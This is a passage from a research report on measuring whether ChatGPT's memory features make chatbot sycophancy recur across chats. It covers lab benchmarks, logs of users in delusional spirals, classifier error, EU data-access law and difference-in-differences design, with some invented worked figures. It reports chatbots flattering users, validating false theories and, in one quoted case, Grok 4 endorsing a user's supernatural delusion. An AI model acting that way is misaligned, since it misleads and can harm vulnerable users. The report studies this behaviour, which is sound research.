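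ChatGPT may have had the same weakness as Mem0 in 2025, since its record of recent chats apparently left out its replies. If ChatGPT rejected a user's theory on Monday, the record it used on Thursday would include the theory but not the rejection.

The instructions around the memories also affect sycophancy. With the full chat, answers to the moral questions switched 12.6% of the time under a minimal prompt, but 21.4% of the time under the prompt that the researchers used for memories. OpenAI could therefore change how sycophantic ChatGPT is by rewording its instructions, without changing what it remembers or announcing a new feature.

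However, notes are not always worse than the conversation itself. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven memory systems with the full past dialogue and with no memory. In one example, a user whose school taught that the Great Wall is visible from space asks whether it is. On factual questions like this, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer suggested by the memory 19% of the time when it had no memory, 33% with the full dialogue and 32–43% with the memory systems. For a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the rates were 27%, 45% and 44–65%.

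In these dialogues the user mentions a belief or preference in passing, so there may have been no correction for the notes to leave out. That could explain why the full dialogue did nearly as much damage as the notes here, but so little in the tests by Bensal and colleagues.

Xiang and colleagues also tried two simple remedies on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Telling the model to use memory only when appropriate helped when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but made it 13 to 21 points worse at personalising. Asking "Are you sure?" generally made the answers worse, so a user who double-checks a flattering reply this way may get the same flattery again.

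### Where memory helped or made no difference

Memory can preserve corrections as well as mistakes. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, the share of moral questions on which Mem0's notes misled the model fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the simulated user accepted the assistant's criticism. When the user had been right from the start, the stored belief or the chat itself corrected the model's answers to 72–87% of the moral questions and 38–43% of the scientific questions it had first got wrong. A saved request for blunt criticism might similarly reduce flattery. Rehberger's profile included notes on how he likes his answers, so ChatGPT does keep preferences of this kind.

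Memory could also protect vulnerable users if the model remembers a past crisis and responds more carefully. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries of the Global South, found little sign of this. In the high-risk cases it examined, the user had usually already mentioned the relevant history, such as an ulcer, surgery or suicidal thoughts, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content but did not add warnings or a referral. However, the study looked at cases that had gone wrong, so it would tend to miss those in which the user's history led ChatGPT to give safer advice.

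Troubling context makes some models more careful. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) used single conversations to compare how models respond to distressed users with and without delusions. When distress was mild, signs of delusion raised the odds of intervention by 62%, although some smaller open models intervened less. If memory carries such signs into later chats, it could make some chatbots safer and others more dangerous.

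Randomized trials with people have found few effects of memory, but they were not designed to detect sycophancy. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, and in the memory condition the model received summaries of their earlier sessions. In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so in every condition the researchers instructed it not to do this. That responsible precaution means the trial cannot show whether memory would have made the escalation worse.

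*Tailored to you* also describes an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which varied whether the chatbot could access previous chats. Access had no effect on how appealing people found the chatbot or on their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. People may take flattery from a friend more seriously, so memory could do harm even if it didn't change the chatbot's replies.

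A chatbot can also become more personal without changing how users express distress. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) gave a stress-management chatbot a memory of data from its users' wearable devices. These users wrote more about their bodies than the control group did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their use of distress words. However, the memory contained measurements, not anything the users had said.

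### Harmful conversations that recur for months

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers the logs of 19 people, with 4,761 conversations in total. Some exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over months, in hundreds of conversations. Nine of the logs contain pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The median conversation was 14 messages long, so these delusions did not depend on a single very long conversation.

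The logs show that users, rather than memory, kept the delusions going. They did by hand what memory does automatically. One user asked the chatbot to write a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several new conversations, revising it along the way, until the chatbot claimed that it had caused "emergent behavior". Other users developed coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot.

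Even users who pasted nothing may have brought up the same theory again themselves, and the study has no comparison that could show what memory added. It codes the content of messages, not what ChatGPT had in its context. It includes only people who came to harm, so it leaves out those who had the same memory features and a passing interest in faster-than-light travel.

A further analysis of such logs by Mehta and colleagues still gives a reason to suspect memory. Of the four pathways in their model, the chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longest. Humans tended to cause sharper shifts that faded sooner. The researchers measured these effects only within single chats, over stretches of up to 20 messages, but the chatbot's influence on itself is the pathway that memory could extend into a new chat.

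A chatbot can help keep a user's delusion going. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots, gives an example in which a user notices that a remembered event was not real. The user writes that "the car memory didn't happen" and asks whether it was a vision implanted from outside reality. Grok 4 endorsed this supernatural explanation, replying that the user had "caught it with perfect clarity".

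Researchers could come closer to separating the chatbot's part from the user's by replaying real logs to a model. The user's words are fixed in the logs, so researchers could vary how much of the past the model receives without changing the user's persistence.

A replay would still test raw history, whereas ChatGPT's memory passes on a selection of the past. The experiments with notes show that a selection can do more or less harm than the full text. A replay also cannot show how the user would have responded to a different reply.

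### What a rollout study should expect

The evidence suggests that memory will increase sycophancy, but by much less than the benchmarks imply. Most chats probably don't involve a false belief. If one chat in ten touches on something the user believes, and memory raises the rate of sycophantic replies in those chats by 20 percentage points, the rise across all chats would be two points. A study that averages over all chats could easily miss it.

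A better plan is to identify users who expressed a doubtful belief or asked for approval of a bad decision before the launch. Researchers could then follow those users' later chats, both in the group that got memory and in the group that waited. Memory could not affect which users were chosen, because they would all have qualified before it launched.

The most informative behaviour to test is agreement with a belief that the user stated in an earlier chat but not in the new one. If the chatbot brings up the user's theory of gravity before the user does, the user's persistence in that chat cannot be the explanation. The GPT-4o results suggest that a study of spring 2025 should look first at chats on related subjects. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) supports this choice, because harmless memories made a model more willing to help with harmful requests mainly when the memory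 and the request shared a theme.

Personal advice and moral questions come next, because memory had large effects on them in the laboratory. Textbook science questions are a useful comparison, because if sycophancy rose as much on them as on moral dilemmas, the cause would probably be something other than memory, such as a general change in the model.

Responses to self-harm and delusions should be tested separately, without assuming the direction of the effect, because signs of delusion made some models in *Lost in Delusion* more likely to intervene and others less likely. Effects may also differ between users, since *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that stored information about a user shifted models' emotional reasoning in favour of privileged personas.

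Most laboratory tests end with the chatbot's reply, so they cannot show what users do next. A user might accept the flattery and repeat it in the next chat, which would strengthen the memory. They might also laugh at it, correct the chatbot or delete the note. The tests with retractions suggest that corrections matter a great deal, but nobody has shown how often ordinary users make them. That frequency could determine whether a sycophantic reply is isolated or the start of a pattern.

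The timing of the effect should depend on which feature launched. Chat-history reference could draw on old conversations from the start. If the text in the context causes the sycophancy, it should jump within days of a user getting the feature, and most for people with long histories. Saved memories began as an empty list in 2024, so their effect should have been close to zero in the first days and grown as the list filled up.

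A second, slower effect may follow as the user's beliefs change. The simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* predict that confidence in a false belief can build up over many exchanges. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language rose gradually during long conversations, though not between separate ones. The rise could shrink or reverse when the chatbot received a running score of how delusional the language had become.

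Temporary chats could help to tell the fast effect from the slow one. In 2025 they did not read memory, so they should not show a jump caused by the text in the context, but they should show a change in the user's beliefs, which the user takes into every chat. The European wait lasted only about four weeks, which is long enough to detect a jump, but a belief that takes months to become firm would barely have begun to change before Europeans could turn the feature on too.

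## How can sustained undesired behaviour be measured, and who has the data?

A rollout study needs an outcome that researchers can count for each user before and after the launch. Researchers can count sustained undesired behaviour in several ways, which can give different answers for the same person. Getting the chats is harder than counting the behaviour, because OpenAI has most of the records that a study of the 2025 rollout would need, and outside researchers do not yet have a working legal route to them.

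### Turning the definition into a number

Suppose the man with the theory of gravity has five chats in four weeks. This case is invented too.

| Chat | Day | What he asks about | Sycophantic reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | His theory of gravity | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | A pasta recipe | No |
| 3 | 8 | Whether to give up his job | Yes: the model says the job is holding back his research |
| 4 | 9 | His theory again | Yes |
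| 5 | 20 | A letter to his landlord | No |

The simplest outcome is whether a user got sycophantic replies in at least two separate chats within a set period, such as 28 days. The man got them in three, so he meets this criterion. For a group, the outcome is the share of returning users who meet it.

Researchers can also start with users who have had one sycophantic chat and count how many have another within, say, 14 days. The man has another after seven days, so his case counts as a recurrence. It would not count if researchers looked only at his next chat, which was about a pasta recipe and gave the model little opportunity for flattery.

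The length of a run of consecutive sycophantic chats shows how long the behaviour lasts. The man's longest run is two, on days 8 and 9. If researchers skip chats in which he offered nothing to flatter, such as the one about pasta, it becomes three. But memory can bring flattery into any chat. The model might have told him that a great physicist shouldn't have to argue with his landlord, and a researcher who skipped that chat would miss the behaviour under study. Reporting both lengths is safer. A single labelling mistake can also change run length a lot, since one in the middle of a run of seven leaves two runs of three.

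The share of users is the best main outcome because it covers everyone. The chance of recurrence covers only people who have already had a sycophantic chat. Memory may change who those people are, so recurrence has to be measured among people whose first sycophantic chat came before the launch.

None of these outcomes alone shows that one chat led to another. If a chatbot flattered users at random in 30% of chats, 47% of users would see flattery in at least two of five chats. The comparison group shows how much recurrence happens anyway. Researchers can also use a stricter measure that counts only flattery about the same belief. Chat 3 would count because the model praised the man's research again, but praise for his singing would not.

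### Why rates per conversation mislead

The share of conversations that are sycophantic can fall even as users get more flattery. Suppose a woman has 10 chats a month and the chatbot flatters her in 2 of them, or 20%. With memory she finds it more useful and has 20 chats a month, 3 of them sycophantic. The share has dropped to 15%, although she is flattered in one more chat each month.

The rate can also rise because people discuss different topics, even if the chatbot's behaviour doesn't change. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They found a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. If memory shifted 5% of all chats from software to relationships, the overall rate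 would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points. Researchers should therefore report rates by topic as well.

Counting users solves the woman's case, but people who chat more have more chances to be mislabelled. Suppose the chatbot never flatters anyone and a labelling system wrongly flags 1% of chats as sycophantic. At least two chats will be wrongly flagged for 1.7% of users with 20 chats and 8.9% of users with 50. If memory makes people chat more, the study will find a false increase in sustained sycophancy. One remedy is to label the same number of chats for each user, perhaps ten drawn at random from each four-week period, and to report the number of chats separately.

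Memory may also change when people start a new chat. A user without memory has a reason to stay in one long chat, where the model still has access to what they said earlier. With memory, the same user can start a new chat each time. The same flattery would then be spread over several chats and count as sustained. Counting days on which a user got sycophantic replies, instead of chats, avoids most of this problem.

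Researchers also have to define returning users by their activity before the launch, for example by requiring two chats in the previous four weeks. If they require users to return after the launch, and memory brings back people who would otherwise have left, the groups with and without memory will no longer be alike. People who never return should stay in the study and be recorded as having no recurrence.

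Even then, one person may use more than one account. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two accounts in its phone apps and switch between them, with separate chats and memory for each. A user flattered once in each account would have been flattered twice, but neither account's data would include a recurrence.

### How a classifier labels chats

Nobody can read millions of chats, so researchers use a classifier, a program that labels each chat. The classifier is now usually a language model given the chat and written definitions of the labels.

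Sharma and colleagues first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove chats with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. The scale closest to this topic is "reality distortion potential". A chat counts as mild if the chatbot is sycophantic or lets a minor factual error pass, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information. Calling the man's theory a breakthrough would probably count as moderate.

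To check a classifier, researchers have people label a sample of the same chats and compare the results. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but a one-level error can still distort a count of moderate and severe cases. For example, a chat that people rated mild and Opus rated moderate would be within one level but wrongly included in the count.

The small model kept almost 90% of the chats that had any moderate or severe rating. Losing about a tenth is tolerable when counting single chats, but the losses compound when measuring recurrence. If each chat has a 90% chance of being kept, a user with exactly two such chats will have both kept only 81% of the time.

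Human labels are also imperfect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations were desirable. Two people guessing between two equally common labels would agree half the time. A classifier checked against such labels cannot be shown to be much more accurate than the people who assigned them.

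Rare behaviour is harder to measure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chats are sycophantic, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag 90 chats correctly and 99 by mistake, so more than half the flags will be wrong. OpenAI accepts some false alarms when measuring rare behaviour because a stricter system would miss too many real cases.

### When labelling errors look like an effect of memory

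Errors that stay the same everywhere make an effect look smaller. Let *p* be the true share of sycophantic chats, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other chats that it wrongly flags. Then:

observed share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If the true share changes, the observed share changes by (*s* − *f*) times as much. With *s* at 80% and *f* at 2%, a true increase of 10 percentage points appears as 7.8, so the study underestimates the effect but gets its direction right.

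Differences in the classifier's accuracy between languages are a more serious problem. Suppose it catches 80% of sycophantic chats in English but only 50% in Polish, and wrongly flags 2% of other chats in both. Suppose also that a model update like that of 25 April 2025 raises the share of sycophantic chats by 10 percentage points in both languages, and that memory has no effect. The measured increase will be 7.8 points in English and 4.8 in Polish. A researcher comparing Canadians who had memory with Poles who were still waiting for it would wrongly attribute the 3-point gap to memory.

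The classifier may also misjudge replies that use memory. A reply that mentions the user's dog, job and favourite theory may seem ingratiating even if its advice is sound. If this raised the share of non-sycophantic chats wrongly flagged from 2% to 4%, and one chat in ten was truly sycophantic, the observed share of sycophantic chats would rise by 1.8 points with no change in the model's behaviour. The classifier can also miss sycophancy if it sees only one chat. For example, the model might tell the man on Thursday that his job is holding back "your research", when nothing in that day's chat shows that the research is a mistaken theory of gravity.

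To find out how large these errors are, researchers need human labels for chats from every combination of region, language and memory status, before and after the launch. A single large sample of English chats would not be enough. The labellers should not know which group a chat came from, so researchers would have to remove the list of memories used that ChatGPT may now show below a reply. Both the labellers and the classifier should see the earlier chat in which the user stated the belief, whether or not ChatGPT had access to it.

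With good estimates of *s* and *f* for each group, the formula can be turned round:

*p* = (observed share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *s* still at 80% and *f* at 2%, an observed share of 9.8% gives a true share of 10%. The correction depends on accurate human labels, and it becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close.

Researchers should also label all the chats with one version of the classifier. OpenAI warns that its measurements may not be comparable over time because its tools keep changing. If it improved its classifier in the week memory launched, weekly figures calculated as the chats came in would jump even if behaviour had not changed.

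Users' ratings cannot replace a classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a study that used ratings as its outcome might record harm as an improvement.

### How common is undesired behaviour?

The two companies have published figures that are easy to confuse, because some count users, some messages and some conversations.

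| What the figure counts | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | OpenAI | 0.07% |
| Messages with such signs | OpenAI | 0.01% |
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week | OpenAI | 0.15% |
| Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | OpenAI | 0.05% |
| Users with possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week | OpenAI | 0.15% |
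| Messages with such signs | OpenAI | 0.03% |
| Conversations with severe potential for reality distortion | Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% |
| Conversations with signs that the user acted on a distorted belief or adopted it | Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% |

OpenAI's October 2025 figures describe the users' state, not the chatbot's behaviour, so a user counted as showing signs of mania may have received an excellent reply. OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired replies in such conversations by 65–80%, but it did not say how common they had been, so the number of bad replies remains unknown. In one test from the same announcement, the earlier GPT-5 behaved as desired in only 27% of difficult mental health conversations. However, OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates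 do not represent ordinary traffic.

The figures from Sharma and colleagues are closer to what a study of sycophancy needs, because the scale rates what the chatbot did. They come from 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The most common way the chatbot could distort reality was by agreeing with what the user already believed. Severe cases made up only 0.076% of conversations, but at 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily.

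Neither set of figures measures recurrence. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment each week, they could be the same people all year or different people each week. If they were different each week, 7.8% of users would be affected over a year, assuming the user base stayed the same. OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing how many of the users flagged in one week are flagged again in the next. Sharma and colleagues could not calculate this because privacy restrictions limited them to one chat at a time.

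Outcomes related to suicide are also harder to use in a study of memory, because users without memory may still get replies informed by their earlier chats on the subject. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations when memory is off. OpenAI has also developed "safety summaries" for risks that become clear only over time, so far for self-harm and harm to others. Outcomes such as flattery about a theory of gravity should be largely unaffected by these safety features.

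### What each source of chats records

To study a rollout, researchers need to know which chats belong to the same user, when they took place and whether the user had the memory feature at the time. For most launches, they also need the user's country and subscription plan.

| Source | Same user across chats | Country | Plan | Date | Memory setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's logs | Yes, by account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, but perhaps not what memory contained |
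| Donated chat exports | Yes | Only if the donor reports it | Only if the donor reports it | Yes | Mostly from the donor's recollection |
| Shared links | No | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| WildChat | Partly, through scrambled internet addresses | Estimated from the internet address | None: access was free | Yes | No ChatGPT memory |

Only OpenAI's logs contain all the variables needed, and even they may not show what ChatGPT remembered about a user in April 2025. If a user turns off chat-history reference, OpenAI schedules the information derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days. It keeps logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. What ChatGPT remembers also changes over time, so unless OpenAI kept dated copies, researchers can establish that a user had the memory feature but not whether that memory contained the false belief.

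The best source available to outsiders is chat histories donated by users. ChatGPT users can download their history and give it to researchers, as the 19 people in the study of delusional spirals did. The history still includes chats from spring 2025 unless the user has deleted them, so a researcher could recruit subscribers in Lyon and Montreal today and study the rollout retrospectively. EU law also gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which in principle includes any profile ChatGPT has written.

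The main weakness of donated chat histories is that they depend on who donates and what they leave out. People may delete their most embarrassing chats first, and temporary chats never enter the history. Few donors will remember their settings from April 2025, but if an export shows ChatGPT saving a memory that month, memory was on. People who had a bad experience may also be keener to donate. These biases matter less if they are equally strong in both regions, but a campaign that recruited worried users in Canada and computer science students in France would not give a usable comparison.

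Shared links, which users create to make a single conversation public, are a poor source of data on sustained behaviour. Nobody can tell which links come from the same user, and people share chats that are funny, impressive or alarming. Shared conversations also omit the lists of memories that ChatGPT shows below its replies, so a reader can't see whether a flattering remark drew on memory.

WildChat is a large public set of conversations from a free chatbot that researchers built on OpenAI's models. The chatbot used OpenAI's programming interface, which does not include ChatGPT's memory features, so researchers cannot use WildChat to measure the effects of memory. They can use it to help estimate how often people bring the same belief back to a chatbot that has no record of their earlier conversations, and to test a classifier on chats in many languages. Following users is difficult, however,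 because people may share an internet address or use more than one.

### Analysing logs without reading them

OpenAI is unlikely to share private chats, and many users would object if it did. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem with Clio, a tool that Anthropic developed for studying conversations while protecting privacy. Language models labelled the chats and wrote a short description of the behaviour in each relevant one. The tool then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of long quotations.

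A study of memory would also need to link each user's chats. The company could do this inside its own systems without anyone reading the chats. A program would label each chat, check whether each user received sycophantic replies on at least two days, and then delete the labels for individual users. The researchers would get only a table of counts by country, plan and week, which is nearly all that a comparison of regions needs. The company would have to merge small groups, such as Pro subscribers in Liechtenstein, with others so that nobody could be identified.

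The human checks are the difficult part, because someone has to read a sample of real chats to measure how often the classifier is wrong. Volunteers who agree to have their chats read could supply that sample. They may write differently from other users, but the study would at least have an estimate of the classifier's error rate in each language.

Outside researchers would still have to trust that OpenAI had run the program as agreed. Publishing the code, the classifier's instructions and the planned analysis beforehand would help. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, from November 2026, offers academics a different kind of support. It announces free ChatGPT Plus for up to 200,000 researchers, which does not give them access to other users' records.

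### Can researchers demand the data?

From January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request ChatGPT data from OpenAI under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act covers such requests to very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI four months to comply, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

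Article 40 of the act offers two routes to data. One, Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on a service's public pages. This data is valuable for studying social media, and a Berlin court has confirmed that researchers can sue for access where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X’s Data*. The route is of little use for studying chatbots because nearly all chats are private.

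Article 40(4) covers data that is not public. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU. The listed risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, which seems to fit a study of reinforced delusions.

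Researchers would apply for ChatGPT's data to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, either directly or through their own country's regulator. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide, so an application made in January 2027 could get an answer around May. If it approves the application, it sends OpenAI a formal request and specifies how the researcher will get access, possibly through a secure system that the data never leaves. OpenAI could ask for changes, but commercial concerns would not automatically justify a refusal. OpenAI should also publish a catalogue of its data, which could give an early indication of whether it keeps records of memory. Researchers may also ask for data that the catalogue omits.

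It is uncertain whether the law covers the chats that matter. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that many chats involve no web search. OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function is arguably one of these. OpenAI may prefer a narrower reading. Its statement to PYMNTS, in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026), refers to the service as "ChatGPT search". Memory may be easier to include because ChatGPT can use memories to write better search queries, which makes memory part of how the search function works.

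The geographical limit could be a bigger obstacle for a rollout study. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers may be based anywhere, but their research has to concern risks in the EU. The EU did not have the new memory feature in spring 2025, so researchers using the law might get records of the comparison group but none of the Canadians or Americans who had the feature. A researcher could argue that chats from outside the EU are necessary to understand the risk to Europeans, and could ask for counts instead of conversations, but no regulator appears to have ruled on such a request. Comparisons between plans or dates within the EU would avoid the problem.

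By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 data requests and none had obtained any data, a Commission official told Brandstätter (2026) in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. The official said the process was improving. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team that requested TikTok data through the official portal on the day it opened in October 2025. The Irish regulator rejected the request the following February on five of seven counts, including failure to prove independence from commercial interests. Companies may also challenge a request under Irish law, and the regulator can withdraw access after granting it, according to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson.

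Researchers studying the 2025 rollout should probably not wait for the law to give them access to data. Some users delete old chats or close their accounts every month, and a successful request in 2027 cannot recover those records. Collecting donated exports now would preserve part of the evidence. For future launches, donors who sign up beforehand could also record their country, plan and memory setting, which exports omit.

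## How would difference-in-differences estimate memory's effect?

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that received a feature with the change in a group that did not. For chat-history reference in spring 2025, the first group is Plus and Pro subscribers outside Europe, and the second is Plus and Pro subscribers in the European group who were still waiting for the feature. Both groups include only subscribers who had saved memories turned on.

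Suppose the outcome is the share of returning users who get sycophantic replies in at least two chats within four weeks. The "before" period runs from 13 March to 9 April and the "after" period from 10 April to 7 May. The figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus and Pro, outside Europe | 4.0% | 5.2% | +1.2 |
| Plus and Pro, European group | 3.6% | 4.3% | +0.7 |
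| Free, outside Europe | 3.0% | 3.6% | +0.6 |
| Free, European group | 2.8% | 3.3% | +0.5 |

Among paying users outside Europe, the share rose by 1.2 points. Memory can't explain all of this, because the share also rose by 0.7 points among Europeans, who did not have the feature. The faulty GPT-4o update of late April could have raised it in both regions. Difference-in-differences removes the shared part:

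estimated effect = (5.2 − 4.0) − (4.3 − 3.6) = 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 percentage points

In the counterfactual where subscribers outside Europe changed as Europeans did, their share would have reached 4.7%. It actually reached 5.2%, so the estimated effect of chat-history reference is 0.5 percentage points.

### What the half point measures

The 0.5 points are the effect of adding chat-history reference to saved memories, not the effect of having memory rather than none. If saved memories had already made false beliefs persist, that harm would appear in all four of the paying users' figures and cancel out.

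The estimate also covers only the effect on people who got the feature, in this case subscribers outside Europe. Economists call this the average treatment effect on the treated. Europeans might respond differently once they get the feature, for example if they use ChatGPT more for work and less for personal advice.

The estimate also applies only to a short period. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that new conversations "build upon what it already knows about you". If so, a user's hundredth chat with the feature may differ from their fifth, and four weeks of data mostly cover early chats.

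### Parallel trends

The subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the feature. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, state this assumption in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes a person would have with and without the treatment. Let *Y*₁(0) be a user's outcome in the "before" period without chat-history reference, and *Y*₂(0) the outcome in the "after" period without it. Parallel trends means:

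average of [*Y*₂(0) − *Y*₁(0)] outside Europe = average of [*Y*₂(0) − *Y*₁(0)] in the European group

Researchers can observe the right-hand side because Europeans went without the feature in both periods. Subscribers outside Europe had the feature in the second period, so researchers can't observe the left-hand side and instead use the assumption to infer it from the right-hand side.

The parallel trends assumption allows the groups to differ in level, as they do in the table. Anything other than memory that changes one group more than the other around the launch biases the estimate.

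The assumption also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the European rise of 0.7 implies a counterfactual of 4.7% outside Europe. But that rise is also 19% of Europe's starting share, and the same proportional growth would have taken the other group from 4.0% to 4.8%, which lowers the estimated effect from 0.5 points to about 0.4. Trends can't be parallel on both scales unless the groups start at the same level or nothing changes, so researchers should choose the scale in advance and explain why. The proportional scale might be better if, for example, a model update makes every reply slightly more flattering.

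Roth and colleagues warn that removing the difference in level by choosing Europeans whose March rate matched the rate elsewhere can create a bias where there was none. To reach 4.0%, the researcher would have to pick Europeans whose chatbot was unusually sycophantic in March. Many of them would return to their normal rate in April anyway. Europe's rise would therefore look too small, and memory would look more harmful than it is.

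Adjusting for other characteristics, such as age, language or how much someone used ChatGPT in February, can make the assumption more plausible. But researchers should adjust only for characteristics measured before the launch. Memory may lead people to chat more, so comparing users who sent the same number of messages in late April could remove part of the effect under study.

### Checking the trends before the launch

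Researchers can test whether the groups moved together when neither had chat-history reference by calculating the same difference for two earlier periods, 13 February to 12 March and 13 March to 9 April. If the share rose by 0.2 points outside Europe and 0.1 in Europe, the false "effect" would be 0.1 points, which is small beside 0.5.

A good result on this test is reassuring but does not prove much. Roth and colleagues repeat an example in which boys and girls grow at about the same rate until around age 13 and then diverge. The divergence does not show that bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, affect height. Similarly, European and non-European chats could develop in parallel until April and then diverge for a reason unrelated to memory.

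The test can also miss a real difference in trends when the data are noisy. Suppose memory has no effect, but the share is rising slightly faster outside Europe in every period, and the test has only a 50% chance of detecting this before the launch. If the estimates are equally precise after the launch, the same drift then has a 50% chance of producing a "significant" effect of memory.

Roth and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how large a violation of parallel trends would overturn the conclusion. In the invented case, the groups drifted apart by 0.1 points before the launch. Ignoring sampling error, the drift after the launch would have to be five times as large to account for the whole estimate. That would be unlikely in an ordinary April, but the faulty GPT-4o update that month makes it more plausible.

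### No anticipation

The estimate also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour because they expect the feature, which economists call no anticipation. In the notation above, this means that *Y*₁(1) = *Y*₁(0) for subscribers outside Europe, where *Y*₁(1) is the "before" outcome of someone who will get the feature later.

Taken literally, the no-anticipation assumption is trivially true, because a feature released in April can't affect outcomes in March. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that researchers usually mean instead that the decision to introduce a treatment has no effect before the treatment begins. This can be false, because people who learn of a plan may act on it straight away.

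Subscribers probably had little to act on before 10 April, since OpenAI announced the launch on the day it began. The Europeans who had to wait are more of a concern, even though they had no date to plan for. If some saved their most personal conversations for later, sycophancy in Europe would have been lower than usual during the wait, and the study would overestimate memory's effect. If others pasted old chats into new ones, they would have imitated the feature by hand, and the study would underestimate the effect.

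When a company announces a feature in advance, *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) recommends moving the treatment date to account for it. That would not help here, because the announcement and launch came on the same day. Researchers could instead check whether Europeans changed what they talked about after 10 April, for example whether chats about relationships became rarer.

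A difference that appears before a launch may come from anticipation, from trends that were never parallel, or from both, so it cannot show which assumption has failed. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) makes this point and develops a way to allow for both problems at once. For the European launch in May, which subscribers had been expecting for weeks, this would be more useful than a test that attributes every early difference to the trends.

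### Free users as a third difference

Regional events could break parallel trends among paying users. Easter fell on 20 April in 2025, and if Europeans took longer holidays than people elsewhere, they may have asked ChatGPT less about work and more about their families. However, this would probably have affected Free users as well.

Free users had saved memories in both regions but did not get chat-history reference anywhere until June. Any difference between their changes must therefore have another cause. In the table, the share rose by 0.6 points among Free users outside Europe and by 0.5 among those in Europe, a difference of 0.1. Subtracting it gives the triple difference:

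triple difference = (1.2 − 0.7) − (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 percentage points

Treating the gap between paying and Free users as the outcome gives the same number. The gap widened from 1.0 to 1.6 points outside Europe and from 0.8 to 1.0 in Europe, so it widened by 0.4 points more outside Europe.

Olden and Møen (2022), in *The Triple Difference Estimator*, showed that this method does not require parallel trends for either plan. Both comparisons may be biased if the bias is the same, because subtracting one from the other removes it. For ChatGPT, the assumption is that, without chat-history reference, the difference between the two regions' changes would have been the same for paying users as for Free users.

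Liu (2026), in *Matched Triple-Differences*, calls this "parallel gaps" and warns against treating it as a weaker form of parallel trends. Either assumption can hold when the other fails. Suppose OpenAI raised the message limit for Free users outside Europe in April, and this alone caused their extra 0.1 points. The simple estimate of 0.5 would then be correct, and subtracting 0.1 would make it wrong. Similar simple and triple-difference estimates therefore don't necessarily show that both are right.

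The third difference helps most with events that affect everyone in a region and least with events limited to one plan. If OpenAI released another feature to paying users outside Europe during the same weeks, Free users would not show its effect, and both estimates would include it.

#### When paying and Free users differ

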